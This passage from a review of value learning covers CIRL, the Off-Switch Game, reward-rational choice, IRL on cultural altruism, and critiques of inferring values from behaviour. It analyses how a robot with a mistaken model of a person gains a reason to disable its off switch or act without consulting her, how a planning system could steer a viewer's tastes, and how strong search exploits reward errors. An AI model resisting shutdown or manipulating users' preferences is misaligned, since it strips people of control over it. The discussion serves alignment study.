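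When both players take this into account, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55). A demonstrator who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid with several areas of high reward. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL to learn from one demonstration, then had to act alone from a random square. An ordinary expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching demonstrator visited the other good areas too. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after the teaching demonstrations. It learned best when it modelled the demonstrator as moderately noisy. Too many reward functions predict the same path if the demonstrator is assumed to be perfect, and the path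 carries no information about the reward if the demonstrator is assumed to move at random.

The teachers in this experiment were programs built with knowledge of how the robot learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced human users to teach in a similar way, which would violate the assumptions of standard IRL. Teaching is also in tension with the argument that evidence is plentiful, because most behaviour isn't teaching. A robot that interprets a person's ordinary work as teaching will misread her. In the office example, it would conclude from two staples that θ is below 0.45, although a person who wasn't thinking about the robot would make two staples even if θ were 0.49.

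### Why a robot might accept being switched off

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In the game, the robot moves first and can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

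Suppose a robot could reorganise Ana's kitchen cupboards. It estimates a 70% chance that she would like the result, which would be worth +6 to her, and a 30% chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −4. Reorganising them without asking is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.0 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, and Ana always decides correctly, she allows the good outcome and prevents the bad one, so asking is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on average.

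The robot gains 1.2 by asking, which is the expected harm that Ana would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for that person. The gain comes from the information in Ana's decision. If lightning controlled the switch instead, waiting would be worth a fraction of 3.0 and the robot would do better to act.

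People aren't perfectly rational, though. The table shows what each choice is worth if Ana makes the wrong decision a fixed share of the time.

| Robot's choice | Ana never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ask first | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should stop asking once Ana errs more than 22% of the time. If it were 95% sure that she would like the new cupboards, an error rate of 3.4% would be enough, and if it were certain, any error rate would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person, as when a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool doesn't offer the child an off switch.

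They also work out the case where the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from asking = σ² × (person's sensitivity) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

Sensitivity here is how much more likely she is, on average, to allow the action if it is slightly more valuable to her. The gain increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions reflect her interests.

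In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when there were many actions to choose from. A robot that had no idea what Ana wanted might seem safest because it would let her correct it, but it would have nothing sensible to propose.

### If the robot misjudges the person

All these calculations use the robot's beliefs about Ana, which may be wrong. If she errs 10% of the time but the robot estimates 30%, it will reorganise the cupboards without asking, although asking would have been better.

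A gap in the robot's list of possible reward functions is more dangerous. Suppose Ana keeps the cupboards as her grandmother arranged them, and none of the reward functions on the list accounts for this. If they all favour the new arrangement, the robot expects to gain nothing by asking her. If it also assumes that Ana sometimes makes mistakes, it expects asking to do harm, which gives it a reason to disable the switch.

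More data can make this worse, as it did for the observer who misjudged how Dina discounts the future. If an assistant made the same mistake and became almost certain that she prefers the snack, it would treat her attempt to stop it ordering one for tomorrow as a slip. Its conclusion would be wrong, but it would no longer have the uncertainty that was supposed to make it defer to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the problem of wrong models of the person to future work. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, and suggest looking for robot policies that work for a class of possible human behaviour. This can help, but only if the class includes something close to how the person really behaves. For example, a robot that considers error rates of 10% and 30% equally likely for Ana should ask, because asking is then worth 3.1, while one that is sure of 30% shouldn't.

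Later work examines the assumption of rationality more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational, and treats the unknown value of the action as a random draw by nature. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends a signal about her preferences, from which the robot estimates how much she values each outcome. The paper proves that if her rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and checks this for several models of limited rationality. This is a good reason not to build systems that ignore their own uncertainty. However, the proof shows only that uncertainty is necessary, and the robot with the incomplete list of reward functions could be very uncertain about everything on the list.

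In the original game, Ana's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that if the robot could learn what she wants in some other way, it might disable the switch first, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

### Larger games

Solving a CIRL game exactly takes a great deal of computation. The standard approach uses an imaginary coordinator who, at each step, chooses what the person would do under every possible reward function. With 5 actions and 10 reward functions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible plans for the person alone.

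*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this. Because the person has full information, the algorithm can work out her response to each reward function separately. This reduces the computation exponentially, and the solution is still optimal. The method can also use models of the person that don't assume perfect rationality, though someone still has to supply the model. In the larger games that this made solvable, the simulated person taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she received more reward.

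*AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a much larger problem. Its games, called assistance games, take place in a world like that of the building game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings of the reward parameters. No computer could keep a separate probability for each setting, so the method builds on techniques for playing large games and on learned models of how people behave. A space this size is closer to the variety of goals that real users have. But the goals still come from a distribution that the researchers defined beforehand, so a bigger game doesn't by itself solve the problem of Ana's grandmother's cupboards.

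### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Switching a robot off is one of many ways in which people reveal what they want. They also demonstrate tasks, compare results, give orders and push a robot's arm away. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all of these as choices from a set of options, even when the person doesn't think of herself as choosing. Each option stands for some robot behaviour, and the usual Boltzmann formula links the choice c to the reward:

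P(c | reward) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour that c stands for)

For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. For a comparison, they are the two trajectories being compared. For a correction, they are the robot's current movement and the movements that different pushes would produce. For a command, they are the behaviours that different instructions would call for.

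Suppose a robot is vacuuming at ten in the evening and assigns a 50% probability to Ana minding the noise. Carrying on is worth −2 to her if she minds and +1 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, she would switch the robot off with probability 88% if she minds and 27% if she doesn't. The robot should therefore raise its probability that she minds to 77% if she switches it off, and lower it to 14% if she leaves it running.

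A robot can therefore learn from what Ana doesn't do, and combine this with her demonstrations and commands by multiplying the probabilities. But someone has to specify the options for every kind of evidence. A robot that didn't know Ana was in the shower and couldn't reach the switch would make the same mistake as the observer who didn't know that Carl's canteen had run out of salad.

### Learning generosity from a cooking game

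Most of this work uses simulated people, but Oliveira, Li and colleagues used real people in *Culturally-attuned AI* (PLOS ONE, December 2025). They propose that AI systems should observe the culture they operate in and learn its values, as children do. They tested this idea on altruism.

The participants were 300 people in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three one-minute rounds of a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, scoring 10 points for each onion soup they deliver. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, and the chef on the right has to walk much further. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time away from cooking. Participants played on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. They weren't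 told that the other chef was always a program. In rounds 1 and 3, the program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In round 1, White participants shared 0.14 onions per soup delivered and Latino participants shared 0.24, a statistically significant difference. In round 2, the program helped half of the participants, chosen at random. Those it helped shared significantly more in round 3 than they had in round 1, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

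Oliveira and colleagues then took 2,958 short recordings from round 1, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Players shared the onion in 476 of them. They fitted one reward network to the White participants' recordings and another to the Latino participants', using the deep maximum-entropy method of Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, with PPO to train the policies. For comparison, they fitted two more networks, one to all the recordings in which players shared and one to all those in which they didn't.

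They compared the networks using a "sharing ratio", the average reward per step along a sharing trajectory divided by the average along a cooking trajectory, after rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. The network trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino, White and non-sharing networks. They then computed the ratio in six new kitchen layouts without training the networks further. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of these, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino network had a higher ratio than the White network in all six.

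In the last test, a donation task, one simulated agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. Both have random expenses, and the first has a much larger income. At each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or gives away 1 unit. An agent using the Latino rewards donated more often than one using the White rewards.

### What the researchers built by hand

The researchers selected and tuned the features themselves, rather than having the networks learn which aspects of the game matter. They supplied 18 numbers, including the chef's position relative to the stove and the bridge, whether there was an onion on the bridge, and whether the other chef had one.

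They also transferred the learned rewards to the donation task by hand, changing "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". On a scale where having the resource oneself is worth 1, the other agent having it was worth 0.08 to the White agent and 0.27 to the Latino agent. They then added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

These steps made the result of the donation task nearly inevitable. An agent that gets more than three times as much reward when the other one has money will usually give more. The mapping is also debatable, because the features included "agent has onion", which seems a more natural counterpart of "I have the resource" than an onion in a pot. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more. Oliveira and colleagues say that if people's behaviour didn't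 match the agents', the AI would be culturally misaligned.

### Does the sharing ratio measure a value?

Oliveira and colleagues interpret the ratio as how rewarding a group considers sharing, compared with cooking. For this to be right, reward functions that predict the same behaviour should have the same ratio. The rescaling removes two harmless differences, since multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ratio, provided the same minimum and maximum apply to both trajectories.

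The maximum-entropy model doesn't account for how a trajectory's reward is divided among its steps. For example, a chef with an onion might have only two routes, each two steps long, one to the pot and one to the bridge. The probability that the chef shares the onion by taking it to the bridge then depends only on the difference between the routes' total rewards.

| Rewards on the cooking route | Rewards on the sharing route | Probability of sharing | Sharing ratio |
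|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 2 | 0, then 1 | 27% | 0.50 |
| 0, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 12% | 0 |
| 3, then 3 | 4, then 0 | 12% | 0.67 |

The predicted behaviour is identical in the last two rows, but the ratios are very different. The chef in the last row has a higher ratio than the chef in the first row, despite sharing less than half as often.

The real game gives the learner more evidence, because players could turn back or wait. The networks' rewards also depended only on the state, which can remove the ambiguity if the learner knows the probability of every action in every state. But these recordings covered only trips from the onion store to the pot or the bridge, and the researchers had cut out the times when players stood still. So the ratio may well have depended partly on how training happened to divide the reward.

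The four ratios came out in the same order as the rates of sharing, so the measure had some meaning here. But that order was already visible in the behaviour, and it isn't clear what the size of the gap between two ratios means. The results from the six new layouts aren't independent of each other, because they all come from the same pair of networks. A better test would have been to count how often each trained agent shared an onion in the new layouts and compare this with people playing the same layouts.

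### From group averages to values

Even a perfectly recovered reward function would describe the average behaviour of these two samples, which may differ for reasons unrelated to culture. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants and 22% of the White ones, and men shared more. Oliveira and colleagues report that the effect of gender was twice that of cultural group, though the difference between the groups remained significant after they controlled for gender, age and politics. If the two effects add up, gender would account for a third to a half of the raw gap. The recordings used to train the networks were not adjusted for gender, age or politics, so the "Latino" reward partly reflects the higher proportion of men in that sample.

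Sharing an onion can also have more than one explanation. Participants received a flat payment however many soups they delivered, so helping could lower their score but not their pay. One player might share out of generosity and another because the score didn't interest them. Being helped once changed how much people shared a minute later, which suggests that the game measures a response to circumstances as well as a lasting value. The reward networks couldn't represent this response, because none of their 18 inputs recorded what the other chef had done in an earlier round.

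Participants also varied widely within each group. The standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, each larger than the group's mean, and the groups differed by only about 0.4 standard deviations. An assistant that used a group's reward function for every member would often be wrong about individuals. The experiment does show that deep IRL can detect a modest difference in how two groups play a game. This is narrow value learning, and extending the result to a culture's values depends on the researchers' interpretation.

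### Separating what a value means from how much it matters

Two groups might also share different amounts because they disagree about what counts as helping. A single reward function can't separate this from a difference in how much they care. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to separate the two by learning them in turn. The "grounding" of a value is a reward function that measures how well an action serves that value, and a person's "value system" is the set of weights they give to different values.

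In their example, a driver has two routes and cares about efficiency and sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency.

The method learns the groundings from comparisons, because choices alone don't show how someone would rank the options they rejected. For each value, experts compare pairs of trajectories and say how much better one serves that value than the other. The amounts matter because the method later weighs a small loss on one value against a large gain on another. A neural network learns a reward function that reproduces these judgements. With the groundings fixed, the method applies deep maximum-entropy IRL to a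 person's behaviour to find only one weight per value.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against proximity, meaning here saving as many people as possible at all costs. Groundings learned from 10,000 comparisons ranked pairs of trajectories correctly at least 98% of the time. The method then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

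The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The learned groundings were almost exact, and the learned policies chose the same routes as the simulated drivers, apart from ties. But some learned weights were wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the method's average estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so the driver's choices weren't enough to determine which of the two she cared about.

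The error would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new route is equally comfortable and takes one unit longer, but saves four units of fuel (in the simulation's rescaled units). It scores higher under the learned weights, because the fuel saving is worth 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 and the extra time loses only 0.45. The real driver doesn't care about fuel, so she would never take it. Anyone who took the weights to be her values would also wrongly conclude that she cares about the environment.

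These conditions were favourable because the simulated agents followed the assumed model, the comparisons gave exact amounts, and the method had the agents' full policies instead of a limited number of recordings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate trajectories on a scale instead of giving exact amounts, but they haven't yet tried the method on real sequences of decisions.

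The method also assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everyone in the society understands them in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this may not hold in multicultural societies. If one group thinks fairness means equal shares and another thinks it means returning favours, a method that gives both groups the same grounding will record their disagreement about what fairness is as a difference in how much they care about it.

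## Objections to inferring values from behaviour

Even if researchers solved every technical problem of IRL, and a system could recover the one reward function that best explains a person's behaviour, some critics would object to treating that function as an account of what the person values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the most comprehensive version of this criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for values and aims to make AI systems satisfy them. They count IRL as a clear example.

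### Eating the whole bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking about it. A well-meaning host who infers that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, which makes things worse if the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that online platforms are in the host's position when they use clicks and viewing time to infer what users want.

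In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. The thoughtful side gains nothing from items beyond a certain number per visit. It also decides whether to open the app.

Suppose Dina uses a video app. Each video she wants is worth 3 to her, and each one she watches takes time worth 1 to her, whether she wanted it or not. She wants five on an average visit, and half of all videos hook her into watching the next, so she watches one more on average after she has had enough. An average visit therefore lasts six videos and is worth 5 × 3 − 6 = 9. The table shows what happens if the app changes.

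| Version of the app | Videos she wants | Videos she watches | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Better videos | 13 | 14 | 25 |
| 90% of videos hook her | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 95% of videos hook her | 5 | 24 | −9 |

Viewing time is the same in the second and third rows, although one change nearly triples the value of her visits and the other removes almost all of it. In the last row she would be better off deleting the app. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a general version of this pattern, in which engagement can rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

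Research on Twitter has found evidence of such a gap. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared a reverse-chronological feed with Twitter's ranking algorithm, which favoured tweets that users were likely to engage with. The algorithm showed more hostile content about political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Like IRL, ranking by engagement treats what people do as evidence of what they want.

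Manners, as well as impulse, can make people's behaviour differ from what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can take either the last apple in the basket or nothing. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. If the description of each option includes whether it means taking the last piece of fruit, a reward function can predict both choices. But someone packing her lunch needs to know that she likes apples, and her refusal at dinner suggests that she doesn't.

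Amartya Sen made a broader version of this point. He distinguished between self-interest, sympathy and commitment (summarised in Peter and Schmid, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, 2005). If Ana washes up because her flatmate's misery upsets her, she acts from sympathy, and a clean kitchen makes her happier too. If she washes up only because she promised to, she acts from commitment and may be worse off. According to *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her view of what should be done, and describe her actual choices. Sen thought that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

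One reply is to include the conflict in the behavioural model. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives the two systems different rewards. An impulsive system that learns only from experience quickly learns that donuts are delicious, but not that they ruin a diet, because that harm comes much later. A planning system can take the harm into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general model, resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. Under this model, a decision someone thought about for a week is better evidence of what they want than one they made in a second.

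These models improve on taking each choice at face value, but they don't determine which system's preferences are the person's own. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the thoughtful side's preferences are the real ones. That seems right when the impulse is to eat potato chips, but less so when someone who plans to work every evening occasionally goes dancing on impulse. We could ask what people would prefer if they were calm, well informed and reasoning clearly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no easy way to find out. An observer therefore still needs a normative assumption to decide which preferences count.

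The objection shows that choices are not the same as values, but choices can still be good evidence of values, depending on the kind of choice. Ben's routes to work are a fair guide to what he wants from a route, because few people wish they had taken a slower road. People often regret evenings spent on a video app, so Ben's evenings there are not a fair guide to how he wants to spend his time.

### Why Miriam gets vaccinated

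A reward function might also leave out something important even if it gives every outcome the right number. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that it leaves out why people value things. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. She values being vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu, not for its own sake.

He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

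V(o) = r(o) + (expected value of the consequences if o happens) − (expected value if it doesn't)

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 15 to 5, a gain of 10. If the injection itself is worth −2, vaccination has a net value of 8. An assistant that stored only the 8 would book the injection every winter. If Miriam became immune, the gain of 10 would disappear and the net value would fall to −2, but the assistant would keep booking the injection. It also couldn't infer that she would want to avoid a colleague who has the flu.

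De Font-Reaulx thinks this matters because people care about far more than their actions show. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone can tell he wouldn't want one there, because it would threaten his health. A system that represented such connections between values could infer values from other values as well as from actions.

His criticism applies to some reward functions more than others. An MDP can include flu as a state and give it a penalty of −100. The reward for being vaccinated is then only −2, and the other 10 appears in the Q-function, where it belongs. De Font-Reaulx himself says that reinforcement learning has the tools for this. But potential shaping can move the penalty from the flu to the decision not to get vaccinated without changing Miriam's behaviour, so we can't tell from her visit to the clinic which reward function is right. We prefer the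 one that penalises flu because we already know why people get vaccinated.

### Aims that no sum of rewards expresses

Other critics argue that a single number per step is the wrong way to represent values. Suppose burgers score 10 for taste and 0 for health, and salads score 0 for taste and 10 for health. Carl doesn't want either taste or health to suffer, so he judges any plan by the lower of its two average scores. Eating only burgers or only salads scores 0. Choosing between them by coin toss each day averages 5 on both, so he prefers that to eating the same food every day.

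No rewards for burgers and salads can reproduce this. The coin's expected reward is the average of the rewards for burgers and salads, so it can't be higher than both. An observer who fitted a Boltzmann model to Carl's lunches, half of them burgers and half salads, would conclude that he is indifferent, and an assistant using that reward might serve him only burgers.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result of this kind. A Markovian reward depends only on the present state and action. If a person has several objectives, a single Markovian reward can rank all policies as the person does only if their overall aim is a weighted sum of those objectives. That excludes maximising the worst score, as Carl does, and putting one objective strictly before another. It also excludes pursuing one objective only once another has reached a set level,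 except in trivial cases.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. We can model this by letting satisfaction grow with the square root of the person's total. For someone who starts with nothing, the certain 5 gives a satisfaction of 2.24 and the gamble gives 1.66 on average. But for someone who already has 100, the certain 5 gives 10.25 and the gamble 10.27, so that person should gamble. The right choice depends on how much the person has accumulated, but a Markovian reward doesn't depend on that. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard formulas for risk aversion can be written as a Markovian reward if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and any sequence of states and actions counts as possible.

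A third class of aims concerns what a person could do. Ana may value being able to move back to her home town even if she never goes. An ordinary reward function can express this in one environment by rewarding the states from which she could still return, but that list of states would be wrong in a new environment.

An easy answer to the examples of Carl's lunches and the gamble is to add the lunches so far or the money so far to the state, so that the reward can depend on them. But somebody has to know which part of the past matters, and a longer history means fewer observations of each state. Skalse and Abate point out that special algorithms can already pursue many aims that a Markovian reward can't express. Algorithms that learn such aims from people are much rarer. Skalse and Abate's standard is also demanding, since it requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. If we only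 want one fixed rule of behaviour that doesn't involve chance to come out best, some Markovian reward will always achieve this.

These theorems are a strong reason not to assume a Markovian reward by default, but they don't show that human values can't be described mathematically.

### Values without an exchange rate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection, which would apply to any single scale of value. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. If she did, a slightly better flat in one country would decide her choice, and it may well not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps in their preferences.

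A probability distribution over reward functions doesn't properly represent a gap in her preferences. Uncertainty about which country she prefers should shrink as the evidence grows, but here there is no preference to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by separate standards such as freedom and security, weighs the standards against one another as far as the situation allows, and then decides. On this view, people construct many of their preferences when they need them, so a learned preference may not carry over to a new situation in which they would weigh the standards differently.

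Some critics accept reward learning for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems. In these tasks, people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a reward function can summarise those trade-offs. For an assistant that serves someone across her whole life, the critics propose a different target. The assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which include admitting ignorance, leaving hard choices to the person, and refusing to help her harm others.

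This is persuasive about hard choices, where an assistant that recommended emigration because it scored 0.1 higher would be offering false precision. It is less clear what a system should do when it cannot hand the choice back to a person, as when it has to divide a hospital's budget between two wards tonight. Any division will trade some values against others. Someone also has to define what a good assistant is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide this collectively. Their proposal replaces part of the problem of learning values with the problem of agreeing on norms. That may be progress, because people who want different things can often agree on how an assistant should behave.

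### One reward for people who disagree

Most datasets contain the behaviour of many people, and most methods fit one reward to all of it. Suppose 100 people work in similar rooms and set their own thermostats. Sixty like it warm, forty like it cool, and everyone finds 21°C acceptable. They all choose according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| Setting | Reward for the 60 | Reward for the 40 | Average reward | Share of all choices |
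|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24°C | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | 43.8% |
| 21°C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 26.5% |
| 18°C | −2 | 2 | −0.4 | 29.6% |

To reproduce these shares, a single maximum-entropy reward has to be 0.50 for 24°C, 0.11 for 18°C and 0 for 21°C. It therefore ranks 21°C last, although that temperature has the highest average reward across the employees and nobody minds it. The learned reward describes somebody who likes both extremes, which none of the employees do. If the company then installs one thermostat for the whole building and sets it to 24°C to maximise the learned reward, forty people will be too hot all year.

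Comparisons between pairs of settings are better here, because people also judge options they would rarely choose for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2024 result that fitting one reward to many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each option gets a point for every option it beats. If everyone answers consistently, 24°C gets 120 points, 21°C gets 100 and 18°C gets 80. The majority's choice of 24°C still wins, but the compromise of 21°C moves up to second place. If people answer with Boltzmann noise instead, the compromise wins with 122 points against 105 and 72, because how often people err depends on how strongly they feel.

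The obvious repair is to learn a separate reward for each person, or separate weights on shared values, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do. This describes the people correctly but doesn't determine how to set the one thermostat they share. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every person and the system obey the axioms of expected utility, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, the system must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and they can't be inferred from behaviour either, because a reward twice as large with half the β produces the same choices. The forty might care twice as much about temperature as the table shows and be more careless with the dial.

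Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that equal weights are often wrong. If most of the people who label text for harmfulness don't notice a certain kind of insult, averaging their labels trains a system to produce it. Giving more weight to the people whom the insult targets may be fairer, and they may also know more about the harm. A person whose rights a plan infringes might get a veto. All these rules need a moral defence, but so does equal weighting, which developers sometimes adopt without noticing that they have made a choice. In the thermostat example, IRL can supply only the first two columns of numbers, up to their scale, and the remaining choices are political.

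### A system that changes its own evidence

People's preferences also change over time. Some economists hold that tastes hardly ever change and that only information does, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1977 paper by Stigler and Becker. If this were right, a system could aim at what people would want if they knew more. The Encyclopedia gives several reasons to doubt it, including that children lose interest in their favourite games and that people often restrain themselves by deliberately changing their own appetites.

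The difficulty is worst when the system causes the change. Suppose Dina enjoys a documentary at 3 and a thriller at 2, but ten evenings of thrillers would change her tastes to 1 for documentaries and 6 for thrillers. Over 100 evenings, documentaries would give her 300. Thrillers would give her 10 × 2 + 90 × 6 = 560 by her tastes at the time, but only 200 by her present tastes. A system that plans ahead to maximise her enjoyment will choose thrillers. Its later observations will show that she loves them, and nobody who looks only at the recent data will see anything wrong.

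We could tell the system to respect her present tastes, but the sums don't distinguish education from manipulation. They would be the same if we replaced thrillers with chamber music, and many people would call that an education. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider several rules, including serving present preferences, serving informed ones, and averaging over a person's past, present and future selves, and find none that works in general. They think an acceptable rule would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing someone, but say it isn't obvious how.

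A partial safeguard is to stop the system from planning around changes in the viewer's tastes. If it chose each evening's film only by her tastes that evening, it would pick documentaries and have no incentive to steer her. It could still shift her tastes by accident, as a navigation app's suggestions can become a driver's habits. Keeping some people or some evenings free of the system's influence would at least show that a shift had happened.

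### Searching where the reward is wrong

A reward that fits ordinary life may also fail because a capable system will encounter situations outside it. Training corrects the reward only in situations like those in the data. In other situations the reward is a guess, and it will be far too high in some of them.

Suppose a learned reward is exactly right for 999 plans in a thousand, but so inflated for the other one that it looks better than any good plan. This reward would do very well on most tests. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans will encounter an inflated one about 1% of the time. A system that picks from 10,000 plans will almost certainly encounter one and choose it, because an inflated plan always scores highest. The chosen plan's true value is then no better than that of a plan drawn at random. The reward is the same in both cases, but the larger search is much more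 likely to include a plan that the reward gets wrong.

This already happens on a small scale. For example, Wiliński and colleagues' fixed reward led a language model to write overlong responses. De Font-Reaulx argues that the problem grows with capability. A system that picks the next song needs information only about what people like to hear, but one that could cause an unprecedented catastrophe needs information about what people think of catastrophes that have never happened, and nobody has had the chance to show this through their behaviour in one.

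His own answer is that such values are easy to infer from more basic ones, since a catastrophe would destroy almost everything people care about. This is convincing for catastrophes that people would recognise as such, but less so for a new technology that improves some parts of life and damages others, where people don't yet agree and may not foresee the effects.

The usual defences each reduce the danger in the example, and we can work out by how much.

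One way to account for uncertainty in a learned reward is to train five reward networks and judge each plan by the lowest of its five scores. If the networks' errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate the same plan is negligible. But networks trained on the same data share some errors. If each network greatly overrates one plan in 1,000, and a tenth of these errors are common to all five, then one plan in 10,000 gets a high score from every network. A search through 10,000 plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one such plan.

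Limiting the optimisation works better in this case. Suppose the system considers plans that people would produce and picks at random from the best-scoring tenth. If inflated plans make up a thousandth of the whole, the chance of picking one is at most 1%, however many plans there are. The drawback is that the system can't do much better than a good human plan, which gives up most of what people hope to gain from a more capable system. The penalties that keep a language model close to its fine-tuned version involve a similar trade-off.

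Suppose people give feedback by inspecting each proposed plan, and they recognise nine out of ten flawed ones. Among 10,000 plans, about ten are flawed, and the system will propose those first. If it learns nothing about the rest from each rejection, at least one flawed plan will get through 65% of the time. In practice the system usually does learn something about similar plans from a correction, as it did when the reward was refitted in Wiliński and colleagues' experiment. Feedback fails where people can't recognise the flaw, or where they find it only after something irreversible has happened.

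These calculations assume that errors are rare, large and unrelated to true value. If errors were modest and as likely to be too low as too high, a stronger search would overestimate the value of the plan it chose, but would usually still find a better plan. Nobody knows which kind of error a reward learned from a whole life's behaviour would have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should optimise a learned reward only in systems with a limited scope, where a mistake can't have large effects elsewhere.

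### Other evidence of what people value

Behaviour is only one source of evidence, and people who accept all these objections often conclude that developers should use another.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Trade-offs people really make, including ones they can't put into words | Little if records already exist | The observer knows how choices follow from wants, beliefs and options |
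| Comparisons | Judgements of options that nobody has chosen or faced | Somebody's time for every pair | The judge understands both options and applies the intended standard |
| Written principles | Reasons, limits and exceptions | Little to write, a lot to agree on | The system reads the words as their authors meant them |
| A language model's knowledge of norms | How people usually judge a very wide range of situations | Little once the model exists | Text reflects what people value, and the model acts on what it knows |

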